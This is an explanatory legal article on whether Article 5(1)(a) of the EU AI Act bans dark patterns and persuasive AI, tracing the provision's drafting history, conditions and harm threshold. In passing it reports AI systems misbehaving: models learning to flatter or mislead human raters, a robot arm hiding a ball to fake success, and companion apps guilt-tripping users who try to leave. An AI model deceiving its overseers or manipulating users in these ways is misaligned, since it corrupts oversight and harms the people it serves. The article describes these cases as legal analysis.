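# Does the EU AI Act ban dark patterns and persuasive AI?

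## What the claim says and how it arose

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it regulates AI without forbidding it, but Article 5 bans a short list of practices outright. The first ban, Article 5(1)(a), concerns manipulation, and press officers, journalists and consultants often describe it as a ban on manipulative AI in general. The claim takes two forms. One is that the Act bans dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. The other is that it bans persuasive AI, meaning any AI system built or used to change what people believe or do, by any method.

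Article 5(1)(a) is narrower than the claim. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only where those techniques aim at or result in a material distortion of behaviour that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A website can use AI to mislead its visitors without meeting all of these conditions. A system that argues openly and honestly is not covered, because it uses none of the listed techniques.

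"Dark pattern" began as a designers' term. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) pointed out in a briefing that EU law has no common definition of it. The briefing's examples include fake countdown timers, disguised advertisements and messages that play on users' emotions until they doubt their own decisions. None of these requires AI. A timer that a programmer has set to restart on every visit, without using an AI system, is a dark pattern but falls outside Article 5, which applies only to AI systems. The Act also doesn't mention dark patterns by name, as Beltrán, who works at the Spanish data protection authority, notes in *Neutralising Deceptive Patterns* (2026).

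"Persuasive AI" is an even looser term. It covers both a chatbot that persuades a smoker to quit and one that persuades a pensioner to hand over her savings.

### Four risk tiers and a list of bans

The Act imposes stricter obligations where the risk is higher. It has four tiers, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), the official commentary on Article 5 (from here on, the Guidelines). Article 5 prohibits practices in the top tier, which pose an unacceptable risk. The second tier covers high-risk systems, for example in hiring or banking, which have to meet a long set of requirements. The third tier carries transparency duties. For instance, a company must tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. The Act leaves everything else alone, apart from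 encouraging voluntary codes of conduct. A persuasive system that Article 5 doesn't prohibit may therefore still fall into the second or third tier.

Under Article 5, a "prohibited practice" is one of three things people do with an AI system: placing it on the EU market, putting it into service, or using it. The European Commission reads all three broadly. A company places a system on the market when it first makes it available there, whether for money or free, as a download or through a cloud service. Putting into service includes building a tool in-house for one's own use. "Use" covers any later point in the system's life and includes misuse that nobody could have foreseen. Research before release is exempt, and the Commission says developers may experiment at that stage with techniques that might count as manipulative in a consumer product.

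The bans mainly concern providers and deployers of AI systems. Providers develop a system, or have someone develop it for them, and market it or put it into service under their own name. Deployers use a system professionally. A firm that builds a sales chatbot and runs it on its own website is both a provider and a deployer. Someone who only uses a chatbot privately at home is neither. The Act also covers providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside the Union. A deployer who uses a system for a banned purpose breaks the law even if the provider's terms of use prohibit that purpose.

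The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans began to apply on 2 February 2025. It originally banned eight practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. In July 2026 an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, added two more bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The amendment also postponed many of the obligations for high-risk AI systems, which led some people to think that the whole Act was on hold. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent information site, it rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban on manipulation still applies.

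### What weight the Guidelines carry

Article 96 of the Act obliges the Commission to publish guidance on how the bans work in practice. The Commission published its Guidelines on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They are the fullest official reading of Article 5(1)(a), and much of the debate depends on them, but they are not binding. According to the European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*, nonetheless expects authorities and courts to find the Guidelines persuasive. Readers tend to give the many examples in the Guidelines too much weight, since the Commission calls them merely indicative and wants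 authorities to assess each case on its own facts.

The Commission approved a draft of the Guidelines in February. The European Commission's cover note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), explained that formal adoption would follow once translations into all the official languages were ready, and that the Guidelines would apply only from then. The Commission formally adopted them on 29 July 2025. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, treats the two versions as one document, which came out in February and has been available in every official language since July. The opening passages of the July version, on the aims of the Act and its four tiers, repeat the February wording. Neither the regulator's page nor these passages give any sign of a change in substance.

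### How the qualifications dropped out

The European Parliament's press office published an early version of the claim. When negotiators reached a political deal in December 2023, the office's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, listed the applications they had agreed to prohibit, including "AI systems that manipulate human behaviour to circumvent their free will". This description doesn't mention harm, though the reference to free will at least suggests that the ban doesn't cover ordinary influence.

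Three months later that phrase was gone too. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and its press release (also titled *Artificial Intelligence Act*, but with a different subtitle) listed "AI that manipulates human behaviour" among the things that would be forbidden. The same sentence limits the ban on predictive policing to predictions based solely on profiling a person or assessing their characteristics, but it includes no such limit for manipulation. European Interest's news item on the vote, *European Parliament approves first AI Act*, went further and reported that applications which manipulate human behaviour "are outright banned".

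Article 5(1)(a) runs to more than ninety words, so a press release or other summary has to leave things out. But summaries could have mentioned harm by adding one word, as the Commission does in its own short label for the clause, "harmful manipulation".

The dark-pattern form of the claim stems more from the publication of the Guidelines in February 2025. Reuters' *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites* opened by reporting that websites would not be allowed to use AI "to trick users into spending money". Four paragraphs later, it describes the banned practice as AI-enabled dark patterns designed to manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments", which is much closer to the law. Someone tricked by an AI-driven shop into buying a five-euro add-on has spent money but has hardly made a substantial financial commitment. The opening also omitted a Commission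 official's statement, quoted later in the report, that the Guidelines were not legally binding.

Guides for businesses then repeated the claim as practical advice. Rocketium's *The EU AI Act*, a software vendor's list of design changes to make in early 2026, includes a "No Dark Patterns" audit among the Act's supposed requirements and leaves out the harm condition. An undated guide from the consultancy CBTW lists the Act among laws that reinforce a ban on dark patterns and summarises it as a ban on "emotional profiling and manipulation". Both parts of that summary are too broad, because the ban on manipulation has a harm condition and the separate ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and educational institutions. Guides like these are decent evidence of what a product designer is likely to hear about the Act, but poor evidence of what the law is.

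The most direct version of the claim comes from an academic article, *Fairness by design* (Lechevalier and Potel Saville, 2025), which states that "dark patterns are prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act". The same paragraph then correctly lists the conditions for the ban, including significant harm, but the unqualified statement is easier to quote. Beltrán more carefully includes the harm condition each time she describes the ban, and says that the Act's provisions on manipulation are meant to address manipulative design where the risk is unacceptable. On that reading, the claim is partly right, because Article 5 does cover some dark patterns.

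Few people seem to say outright that the Act bans persuasive AI. The idea spreads more by implication, through people who take "manipulation" to mean persuasion in general, or who work in advertising and are unsure what the Act allows. *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*, an article in the trade publication PPC Land, says that tools for optimising persuasion in advertisements face particular scrutiny. A nervous marketer might take that for a ban, but the headline implies that some influence is permitted.

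### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

Careless summary explains only part of this. The provision itself grew during the negotiations, and it grew towards dark patterns.

When the Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, the ban covered only subliminal techniques, meaning those that work beyond a person's consciousness. It applied only when someone used them "in order to" distort behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The Commission's example was an inaudible sound played in lorry cabs to keep drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, with AI finding the most effective frequency. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, thought such examples bordered on the fantastical, and suspected that a cynic would see more "rhetorical value than practical effect" in the ban. More seriously, they argued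 that a ban that depends on intent is easy to dodge, because few vendors will admit that they mean to distort behaviour, and because a vendor can sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it. They also argued that the harm requirement left manipulative systems lawful so long as they were unlikely to harm an individual.

On the day of the proposal, the European consumer organisation BEUC objected in *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* that it covered physical and psychological harm but not monetary loss or economic discrimination. This was the central gap for anyone worried about dark patterns, since a manipulative checkout page usually costs its victim money.

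The text that became law in 2024 met several of these objections:

| | Proposal of April 2021 | Final text of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal only | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Link to behaviour | Used in order to distort it | Distortion as the objective or merely the effect |
| Test for distortion | Not spelled out | Appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision, leading to a decision the person would not otherwise have made |
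| Who may suffer the harm | The person or another person | The person, another person or a group |
| Kind of harm | Physical or psychological | Physical, psychological or financial |
| Degree of harm | No minimum | Significant |

Much of the widening of the ban came from the European Parliament. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* credits Parliament's amendments with adding manipulative and deceptive techniques and the protection of groups, and traces the inclusion of financial harm to Parliament as well. Because the text now covers the "effect" of distorting behaviour, a provider can no longer escape the ban simply by denying any intent to distort it. The word "significant" narrowed the ban, since the 2021 text, on its face, covered any physical or psychological harm.

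The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023) reproduces draft wording from April 2023 that already included the manipulative and deceptive techniques, the word "effect" and the requirement of significant harm. Parliament announced the political deal more than seven months later without mentioning harm, so the requirement was not a late compromise that the press office might have missed.

Some scholars would have liked the provision to go further. The legal scholar Mark Leiser, whose proposal The Regulatory Review summarises, wants to replace the vague term "subliminal techniques" and base the reach of Article 5 on a detailed understanding of how dark patterns harm consumers. His proposal concerns what the ban ought to cover, and it would be largely unnecessary if the wording already covered dark patterns clearly.

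The new wording also made the Act read more like a law that does prohibit dark patterns. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, forbids platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. The Future of Privacy Forum compares that article and its recital (a numbered explanation at the start of an EU law, which guides interpretation but is not a rule) with recital 29 of the AI Act. Both laws refer to deceiving or nudging people and to impairing their autonomy, decision-making and free choice. Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 25 of the DSA does not require significant harm, but a lawyer who knows the DSA may assume from the shared vocabulary that the two bans match.

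## Which kinds of persuasion the ban can reach

A practice falls under Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets four conditions at once. The European Commission lists them in the Guidelines, here in shortened form:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
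4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

It must also be plausible that the technique causes the distorted behaviour and that this behaviour causes the harm. Suppose a shop's chatbot lies to a customer about how many sofas are left, but the customer had already decided to buy one. The lie may sway other customers, but it didn't cause this purchase, so this customer's losses from the purchase don't count.

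Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the July 2026 amendment left the wording of Article 5(1)(a) unchanged in substance. The European Commission wants authorities to interpret all the bans narrowly because breaches interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. But it often reads individual terms broadly, especially on intention.

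### What counts as an AI system

The Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems*, a law firm's summary of the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). The ban therefore doesn't cover the restarting countdown timer, or hand-coded pre-ticked boxes and hidden cancel buttons, however much money they cost people.

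The answer can change when a learning system chooses who sees a deceptive design, even though the design itself may be as crude as before. Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, imagines a system that learns that a user is especially susceptible to time pressure and then floods that user with deceptive designs that exploit it.

Other cases are less clear. *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, found no obvious logic in the Commission's examples of what is and isn't AI. It also argued that the Commission had magnified a contradiction in recital 12 of the Act about rules that people alone define. A static web page that a designer built with an AI coding assistant is also hard to classify, because the finished page follows fixed rules but the Commission accepts that deceptive AI-generated content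 can fall under the ban.

### Three kinds of technique

The Act defines none of the three techniques, so the working definitions are the European Commission's.

Subliminal techniques influence people who are unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effect on their decisions and opinions. A standard example is an image that an AI system flashes during a video too briefly for viewers to notice. The Commission's list also includes directing people's attention to one thing so that they overlook another, and altering users' sense of time to make them impatient. These two techniques are much closer to what web designers do than flashing hidden images is.

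Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. They typically exploit cognitive biases or psychological weaknesses. One example is a system that uses personal data to write messages so persuasive to one individual that they cause significant harm. Manipulating people openly does not by itself exempt a company from the ban, because the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist.

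Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that imitates the voice of a friend or relative to run a scam. Disclosing that a chatbot is an AI lowers the risk of deception, but the Commission thinks a chatbot could still break the ban even with that disclosure.

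One technique is enough, but a combination can be more powerful because people are less likely to question a false claim when a system has already stirred up their emotions. The Commission treats dark patterns prohibited by the DSA as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm. An AI-driven dark pattern will therefore usually involve a technique that the ban covers. It is harder to determine how far the pattern distorts behaviour and how much harm it does.

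A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), may apply if a system exploits a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires no particular technique, although the Bundesnetzagentur mistakenly lists the three techniques as a condition of both bans. Systems that exploit other weaknesses, such as grief, can still fall under Article 5(1)(a) if they do so by manipulation.

### "Purposefully" does not require a human purpose

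In the European Commission's interpretation, a system can break the ban even if neither its provider nor its deployer wanted it to manipulate anyone. Although the ban uses the word "purposefully", the Commission looks at the technique and the system's behaviour rather than at anyone's intent. A model may learn to manipulate from training data that contain many examples of manipulation. It may also learn to do so through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people rate highly. A model can earn high ratings by flattering or misleading the raters as well as by giving better answers.

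Deception can arise in the same way. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) describes a simulated robot arm that researchers trained with human feedback to pick up a ball. Without any instruction to deceive, the arm learned to hide the ball from the camera with its hand, which gave a false impression of success.

The ban doesn't cover incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely. The European Commission takes a similar view of hallucinations, the false statements that generative AI produces without its developers intending it. These may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users about the system's limits and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended for nor used in sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. A chatbot that invents the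 date of a battle for a pub quiz probably falls outside the ban, but one that invents the dose of a medicine on a health insurer's website may not.

Learned manipulation is hard to separate from incidental manipulation, since no human intends either. Franklin and colleagues offer a workable test, drawn from earlier research that the Commission also cites. They ask whether the manipulation happened by chance or forms a systematic pattern that serves one of the system's objectives. Under this test, a chatbot that makes customers feel guilty whenever they try to cancel is using a technique, but if it did so only once, the manipulation would be incidental.

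The Commission's version also takes the provider's precautions into account. This is logically odd, because being careless about an effect is not the same as intending it. But it makes the ban work partly like a negligence rule, which gives providers a reason to test for manipulation before release.

### When influence becomes material distortion

The technique must also have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The European Commission takes this to mean substantially reducing their ability to make free and informed decisions, which excludes minor influence. To make an informed decision, people need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and the effects the AI system may have on their behaviour.

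The objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself. It differs from the "intended purpose" in the product's documentation, where few companies would mention manipulation. The ban can also apply without such an objective if the system has the effect of distorting behaviour. The Commission gives the example of a chatbot that its provider meant to encourage healthy habits, but that exploits users' weaknesses and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if some users can be expected to follow the advice and suffer serious harm, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions. The provider is not responsible for changes it could neither foresee nor control, such as a user's depression after events in their private life.

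In the Commission's view, authorities can act before a system has swayed anyone, as long as scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life impact give sufficient grounds for thinking it is capable of distorting behaviour. This arguably stretches the wording of Article 5(1)(a), where "reasonably likely" describes the harm. The distortion has to be the system's objective or effect, and an effect has normally already happened. A company could argue this in court and cite the Commission's own advice to read the bans narrowly.

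The Commission takes its more generous reading from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling to consumers. The directive's consolidated text (European Union, 2026) defines materially distorting consumers' behaviour as appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and thereby causing them to take a transactional decision they would not have taken otherwise. The AI Act uses almost the same words but leaves out "transactional", so its test also covers decisions about health or how to vote.

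Under the UCPD, authorities ask how a practice is likely to affect the average consumer, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. They judge the typical reaction and don't have to prove that it affected a certain percentage of customers. In *Compass Banca*, a judgment of November 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions, as the European Commission notes. The Court has also held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a distorting way.

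For the AI Act, the Commission adapts the test to the average individual in the group that a system targets. This works badly for personalised AI. If a chatbot writes a message for a widower using what he has told it about his wife, an average person's likely reaction is a poor guide to its effect on him. Authorities may then consider the specific individual instead, as they may when a system harms a particular vulnerable group. The Commission presents this as a fallback for when the average-person test is difficult or ineffective, but it could easily become the normal approach for chatbots that adapt to every user.

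### Lawful persuasion and advertising

Honest persuasion also leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, so a large effect doesn't by itself prove manipulation. The European Commission looks mainly at how the influence works. Lawful persuasion is open about what the system is doing, gives people relevant and accurate information, and leaves them able to weigh it and decide freely. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. A company that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge to support them better is persuading them, but it is manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions to offer products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

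Consent can make even subliminal techniques acceptable. The Commission gives the example of a language-learning system that uses them openly to help people learn faster, and only with users who have freely agreed. Recital 29 similarly allows medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards. Compliance with other laws, such as the rules on personal data, also counts in a system's favour but does not guarantee that the system is allowed.

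Under the European Commission's published text of recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, that comply with the law are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation. An advertiser may therefore use AI to match advertisements to people's preferences. But the words "in themselves" limit this protection, so an advertisement that relies on a hidden or deceptive technique is not exempt just because it is an advertisement.

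Some of the European Commission's markers describe admirable persuasion better than lawful persuasion. The Commission says, for instance, that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, while manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. But many honest salespeople sell things their customers don't need, and Article 5(1)(a) doesn't require anyone to serve the customer's interests. A system that fails to meet any one of the ban's four conditions is outside the ban, even if it falls short of the Commission's ideal of persuasion.

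### Two test cases: snacking and voting

Leiser describes an experiment on snacking that shows how persuasion can meet some of the ban's conditions without meeting others. Kaptein and colleagues used a questionnaire to profile each participant's susceptibility to persuasion. The participants then tried to snack less between meals and reported their snacking by text message. Without their knowledge, the text messages they received contained persuasive content, which varied between groups. People whose messages matched their profile cut down more than the others. Leiser calls the decrease significant but doesn't say how large it was.

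Purely scientific research like this would be exempt today, but suppose a company sold an AI system that did the same thing. Its users would know they were getting messages, but not that the system had chosen the wording to suit their weak spots. The European Commission counts not knowing how an influence works as a form of unawareness, so the system might well be using a subliminal or manipulative technique. Material distortion is much more doubtful, because the users had already decided to snack less and the messages helped them stick to that decision.

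If the company used the same profiles to sell expensive loans, there would be a much stronger case that it distorted users' behavior. The users would not have already decided to borrow, and the hidden tailoring would work against their interests. An authority would still have to show that the tailoring substantially weakened their ability to decide, and a small rise in sales might not be enough to show this.

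A campaign chatbot that tells voters it is an AI working for a candidate and argues from accurate facts uses none of the three techniques, unless it also manipulates people in some other way. Article 5(1)(a) does not limit how persuasive an honest argument may be.

If the chatbot argues from false facts, whether the ban applies depends on why it produced them. Invented statistics could amount to a deceptive technique if the campaign ordered them or if the model learned to produce them because they persuade people. Occasional errors might be treated as hallucinations, but the campaign would have a weaker excuse than most because the Commission names elections among the sensitive contexts.

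The authority would have to prove material distortion separately. The Commission's account of impaired decision-making covers how people form opinions and beliefs, so a chatbot that misleads voters about a candidate's record could qualify. But a survey in which voters rate the candidate a few points higher after the conversation shows a change of opinion, and Article 5(1)(a) also refers to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken. Evidence that the false claims were likely to change votes would come closer to meeting the test. The authority would still have to establish significant harm.

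### Are the terms too vague?

Two academic critiques of the ban's vocabulary predate the final Act, and parts of both are now out of date. Leiser worked from a leaked draft of the final agreement and called for precise definitions and broader protection. But his criteria for the ban assume that the manipulation must be subliminal and the harm physical or psychological, and the final text is wider on both points.

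His more lasting concern is manipulation that designers build beneath the visible interface, such as slowing a system's responses as users decide, to make them doubt themselves. The European Commission partly addresses this by listing manipulation of users' sense of time as a possible subliminal technique.

Franklin and colleagues criticised the amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 for leaving their central concepts undefined, and proposed definitions. The European Commission's Guidelines, published about eighteen months later, come close to several of these. The Commission's account of subliminal techniques closely follows the broad definition they recommended, which covers influence that works in ways, or has effects, that the person doesn't notice. Its account of an informed decision includes their point that people should understand how the AI may be affecting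 them.

These definitions give authorities some guidance, but they are still vague. The Commission explains "appreciable" impairment as "substantially" reduced ability, which replaces one word of degree with another. It also defines manipulative techniques as ones that undermine autonomy and free choice, and describes material distortion in much the same terms. So it is not obvious how much more an authority must prove to show distortion once it has found a manipulative technique.

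Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover the distortion of preferences (what people like and dislike) as well as behaviour. They feared that a system could change someone's preferences now and cause harmful behaviour only much later. For example, a video app might spend months making gambling look glamorous to a user who places no bets until the following year. The final text still refers only to behaviour. The European Commission partly addresses this by taking opinions and beliefs into account and by accepting that harm may take time to appear. An authority would still have to link the app to a decision the user would not otherwise have made, and that link would be hard to prove after a year of gradual influence.

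## The requirement of significant harm and what it leaves out

An AI system can trick people into decisions they would not otherwise have made without breaking Article 5(1)(a). The ban applies only if the distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An early draft of the Act required less harm than the final version. *Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025), a doctoral thesis on EU AI law, describes the draft, which leaked in April 2021, shortly before the official proposal. One provision covered AI systems that manipulate people through the way an interface presents their options, and it required only that people act, decide or form an opinion "to their detriment". Under that wording, an AI-driven checkout page that tricked a customer out of a few euros could have been illegal. The official proposal left the provision out.

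### Types of harm

The European Commission distinguishes physical, psychological, and financial or economic harm. Physical harm includes injury, illness, and damage to property. Psychological harm is harder to measure and may build up for a long time before anyone notices. Financial and economic harm includes lost money and exclusion from financial services. One type of harm often leads to another, as when an addictive app makes a user anxious and the anxiety causes insomnia. The Commission therefore wants authorities to look at the combined effect.

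Damage to society can add to these harms, but the list does not include it as a separate type. A voter who chooses a candidate because of the campaign chatbot's false claim has lost something important, but usually not health or money. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts automated decisions that have a "significant effect" on people. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that profiling citizens for political targeting could have such an effect without causing the significant harm that the AI Act's ban requires.

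### What makes harm significant

The Act doesn't define significant harm. Recital 29 refers only to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. For more detail, the European Commission draws on other EU laws that use the same concept. The two court rulings it cites, *Waddenvereniging* and *Sweetman*, are about nature conservation, so the analogy with financial loss is loose.

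The European Commission derives several factors from this comparison. Authorities should judge the severity of the harm by its observable effects and consider the context, including the victim's existing situation and the cumulative effect of repeated actions. A loss that one customer barely notices may leave another unable to pay the rent. Authorities should also consider how intense the harm is and how many people it affects. The victims' vulnerability matters too, because harm that is tolerable for most adults may be unacceptable for a child. Long-lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold, while brief and reversible effects may not, unless they occur often.

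The Commission's examples range from bruises and temporary discomfort, which normally do not reach the threshold, to deaths, serious damage to health, the destruction of property, and systems that encourage people to harm themselves or commit crimes. Neither the Act nor the Guidelines provides a similar scale for financial harm or sets a monetary threshold. The main example of financial harm, a chatbot that offers fraudulent products, is circular because it assumes that the losses are significant.

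### How likely is "reasonably likely"?

An authority can act before anyone is hurt, because the ban also covers harm that is "reasonably likely". The wording that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which Franklin and colleagues reproduce, covered harm that was "likely". The European Commission takes the final phrase to require an objective judgement of whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. Such steps include explaining what the system can and cannot do, giving users control over it, complying with other relevant laws and following industry standards.

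Precautions are therefore a company's best defence, but it is unclear how much they protect the company once significant harm has occurred. Article 5(1)(a) applies to a system that "causes" significant harm and makes no exception for careful providers. Recital 29 mentions foreseeability only for factors outside the system and outside the company's control. A court that stuck closely to the text could give precautions less weight than the Commission does.

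The Guidelines also do not quantify "reasonably likely" or specify whether it refers to each user or to all users together. Suppose a chatbot drives one user in 100,000 to serious self-harm. Any given user is very unlikely to suffer this, but a provider with ten million users should expect about a hundred cases. The European Commission's example of a chatbot that pushes people to exercise without rest or water suggests that the total matters, because only "certain users" need to be at risk in that example.

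### Manipulation that the ban leaves out

The European Commission's Guidelines state that the Act's ban does not, in principle, cover AI systems that manipulate, deceive or exploit people but are not reasonably likely to cause them significant harm. Other EU laws still apply to these systems.

One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Users may feel physical discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers this temporary, unavoidable and outweighed by the benefit to their health. Another is security training in which an AI system sends employees fake phishing messages. These exploit cognitive biases without the employees' knowledge and distort their behaviour, but only briefly and to teach them to spot real attacks.

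Both systems have a good purpose, but the exclusion doesn't depend on purpose. A shop that deceives its customers purely for profit also escapes the ban if the harm is too small, so the exclusion is less generous to users than these two examples suggest.

The same limit applies to dark patterns. In its Guidelines, the European Commission counts dark patterns that the DSA prohibits as examples of manipulative or deceptive techniques "when they are likely to cause significant harms". Quoting the sentence without that condition can make it sound as if the AI Act had taken over the DSA's ban. The wording is also odd, because it makes harm part of what counts as a technique, although harm is a separate condition of the AI Act's ban. This makes no practical difference, since a dark pattern that is unlikely to cause significant harm falls outside that ban either way.

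EU legislators can ban an AI practice without requiring significant harm. The two bans they added in July 2026, on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, have no such requirement.

### An invented example: small losses and large loans

In one hypothetical case, an online shop uses an AI system to write false scarcity messages, such as "only two left", which cost each of 2 million users 15 euros. In another, a lender uses an AI system to find people who are already in debt and covertly steer them into loans of 20,000 euros, for instance by sending offers when the system infers that they are most anxious about money.

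| | False scarcity messages | Covert steering into loans |
|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes | Yes |
| Technique | Deceptive, because the messages are false | Manipulative, because the system secretly exploits anxiety |
| Material distortion | Probably, if people buy things they would otherwise have left | Probably, if people take loans they would otherwise have refused |
| Loss per person | 15 euros, once | Years of interest and a higher risk of default |
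| Significant harm | Doubtful | Very likely |

The two systems differ mainly on the last condition. The shop's customers lose 30 million euros in total, and the lender would have to make 1,500 loans of 20,000 euros to reach the same sum. Even that comparison may overstate the borrowers' losses, because they receive the money they borrow. They are harmed by the interest, the fees and the danger of sinking further into debt. For people who already owe more than they can repay, that harm is severe, lasting and hard to reverse.

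The loans may fall under Article 5(1)(b), the separate ban on exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The European Commission says that a social or economic situation can be temporary and can include over-indebtedness, and that this ban should apply instead of Article 5(1)(a) when a system targets such a group. An authority then doesn't have to show that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that these groups are less able to protect themselves. It must still show that the system materially distorted behaviour, and the threshold of significant harm is the same, though a system can reach it more easily when it targets vulnerable people. The Commission recommends a precautionary approach for these groups, and one of its examples is an AI-powered toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges,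 such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

### Do small losses add up?

The shop's messages are harder to classify, and there is a serious argument that the ban covers them. Under recital 29, nobody has to prove that the shop intended to cause significant harm. An authority also doesn't have to wait for the losses to occur. The recital includes harms that accumulate over time, and the European Commission lists the number of people affected among the factors that make harm significant. The Commission also asks authorities to consider indirect and systemic effects as well as direct ones. Article 5(1)(a) itself refers to harm to a "group of persons", and the shop's 2 million customers have suffered a large loss as a group, 30 million euros in total. If every member of the group had to suffer significant harm individually, the mention of groups would seem to add very little.

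However, the European Commission writes in one clause of the Guidelines that the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant" in each case. On the natural reading, a large number of victims can make serious harm worse but cannot make trivial harm significant. Fifteen euros is trivial for most people. The mention of groups may also have another explanation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the European Parliament added it to prevent discriminatory effects.

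Part of the disagreement comes from treating harm added up over time and harm added up across people as the same thing. Adding up one person's losses over time is fairly uncontroversial. If the shop tricks the same customer out of 15 euros every week, she loses 780 euros a year, which may well be significant if she is poor. Adding up single losses across many people is much more doubtful, because the recital's phrase about accumulation over time doesn't clearly cover it. The argument for doing so has to rest on the reference to groups and on the factor of scale, and the Guidelines do not explain how that factor fits with the requirement that each individual effect be significant.

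An authority may do better to look for the worst-affected customers, since harm to one person can be enough under Article 5(1)(a). The 2 million customers probably include some compulsive shoppers, for whom constant false urgency leads to much larger debts. The authority would have to show that the messages caused this harm and that the shop could have foreseen it, but it would not need to add up the 15-euro losses across customers. Without such evidence, the one-off loss is more likely to fall outside the ban than inside it, though the Guidelines are not binding and a court could give more weight to the total loss.

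### AI companions

Whether the ban covers an AI companion, a chatbot that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, can depend heavily on the harm condition. The European Commission uses very similar companions as examples of what the ban covers and what it doesn't. In its discussion of psychological harm, it describes an app that imitates human emotions and uses emotional cues to make users dependent, which may lead to suicidal behaviour. Its list of systems outside the ban includes a companion that also has human-like features and responds to emotions, which makes users more engaged, but that doesn't otherwise manipulate them in a way that is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

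A designer can't tell from a product's features alone which description fits it. The answer depends largely on what happens to users, which the provider may learn only after months of use.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular companion apps respond when users try to leave. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and classified them by hand. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, while others hinted at something the user would miss or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish,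 which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion doesn't need this tactic to function.

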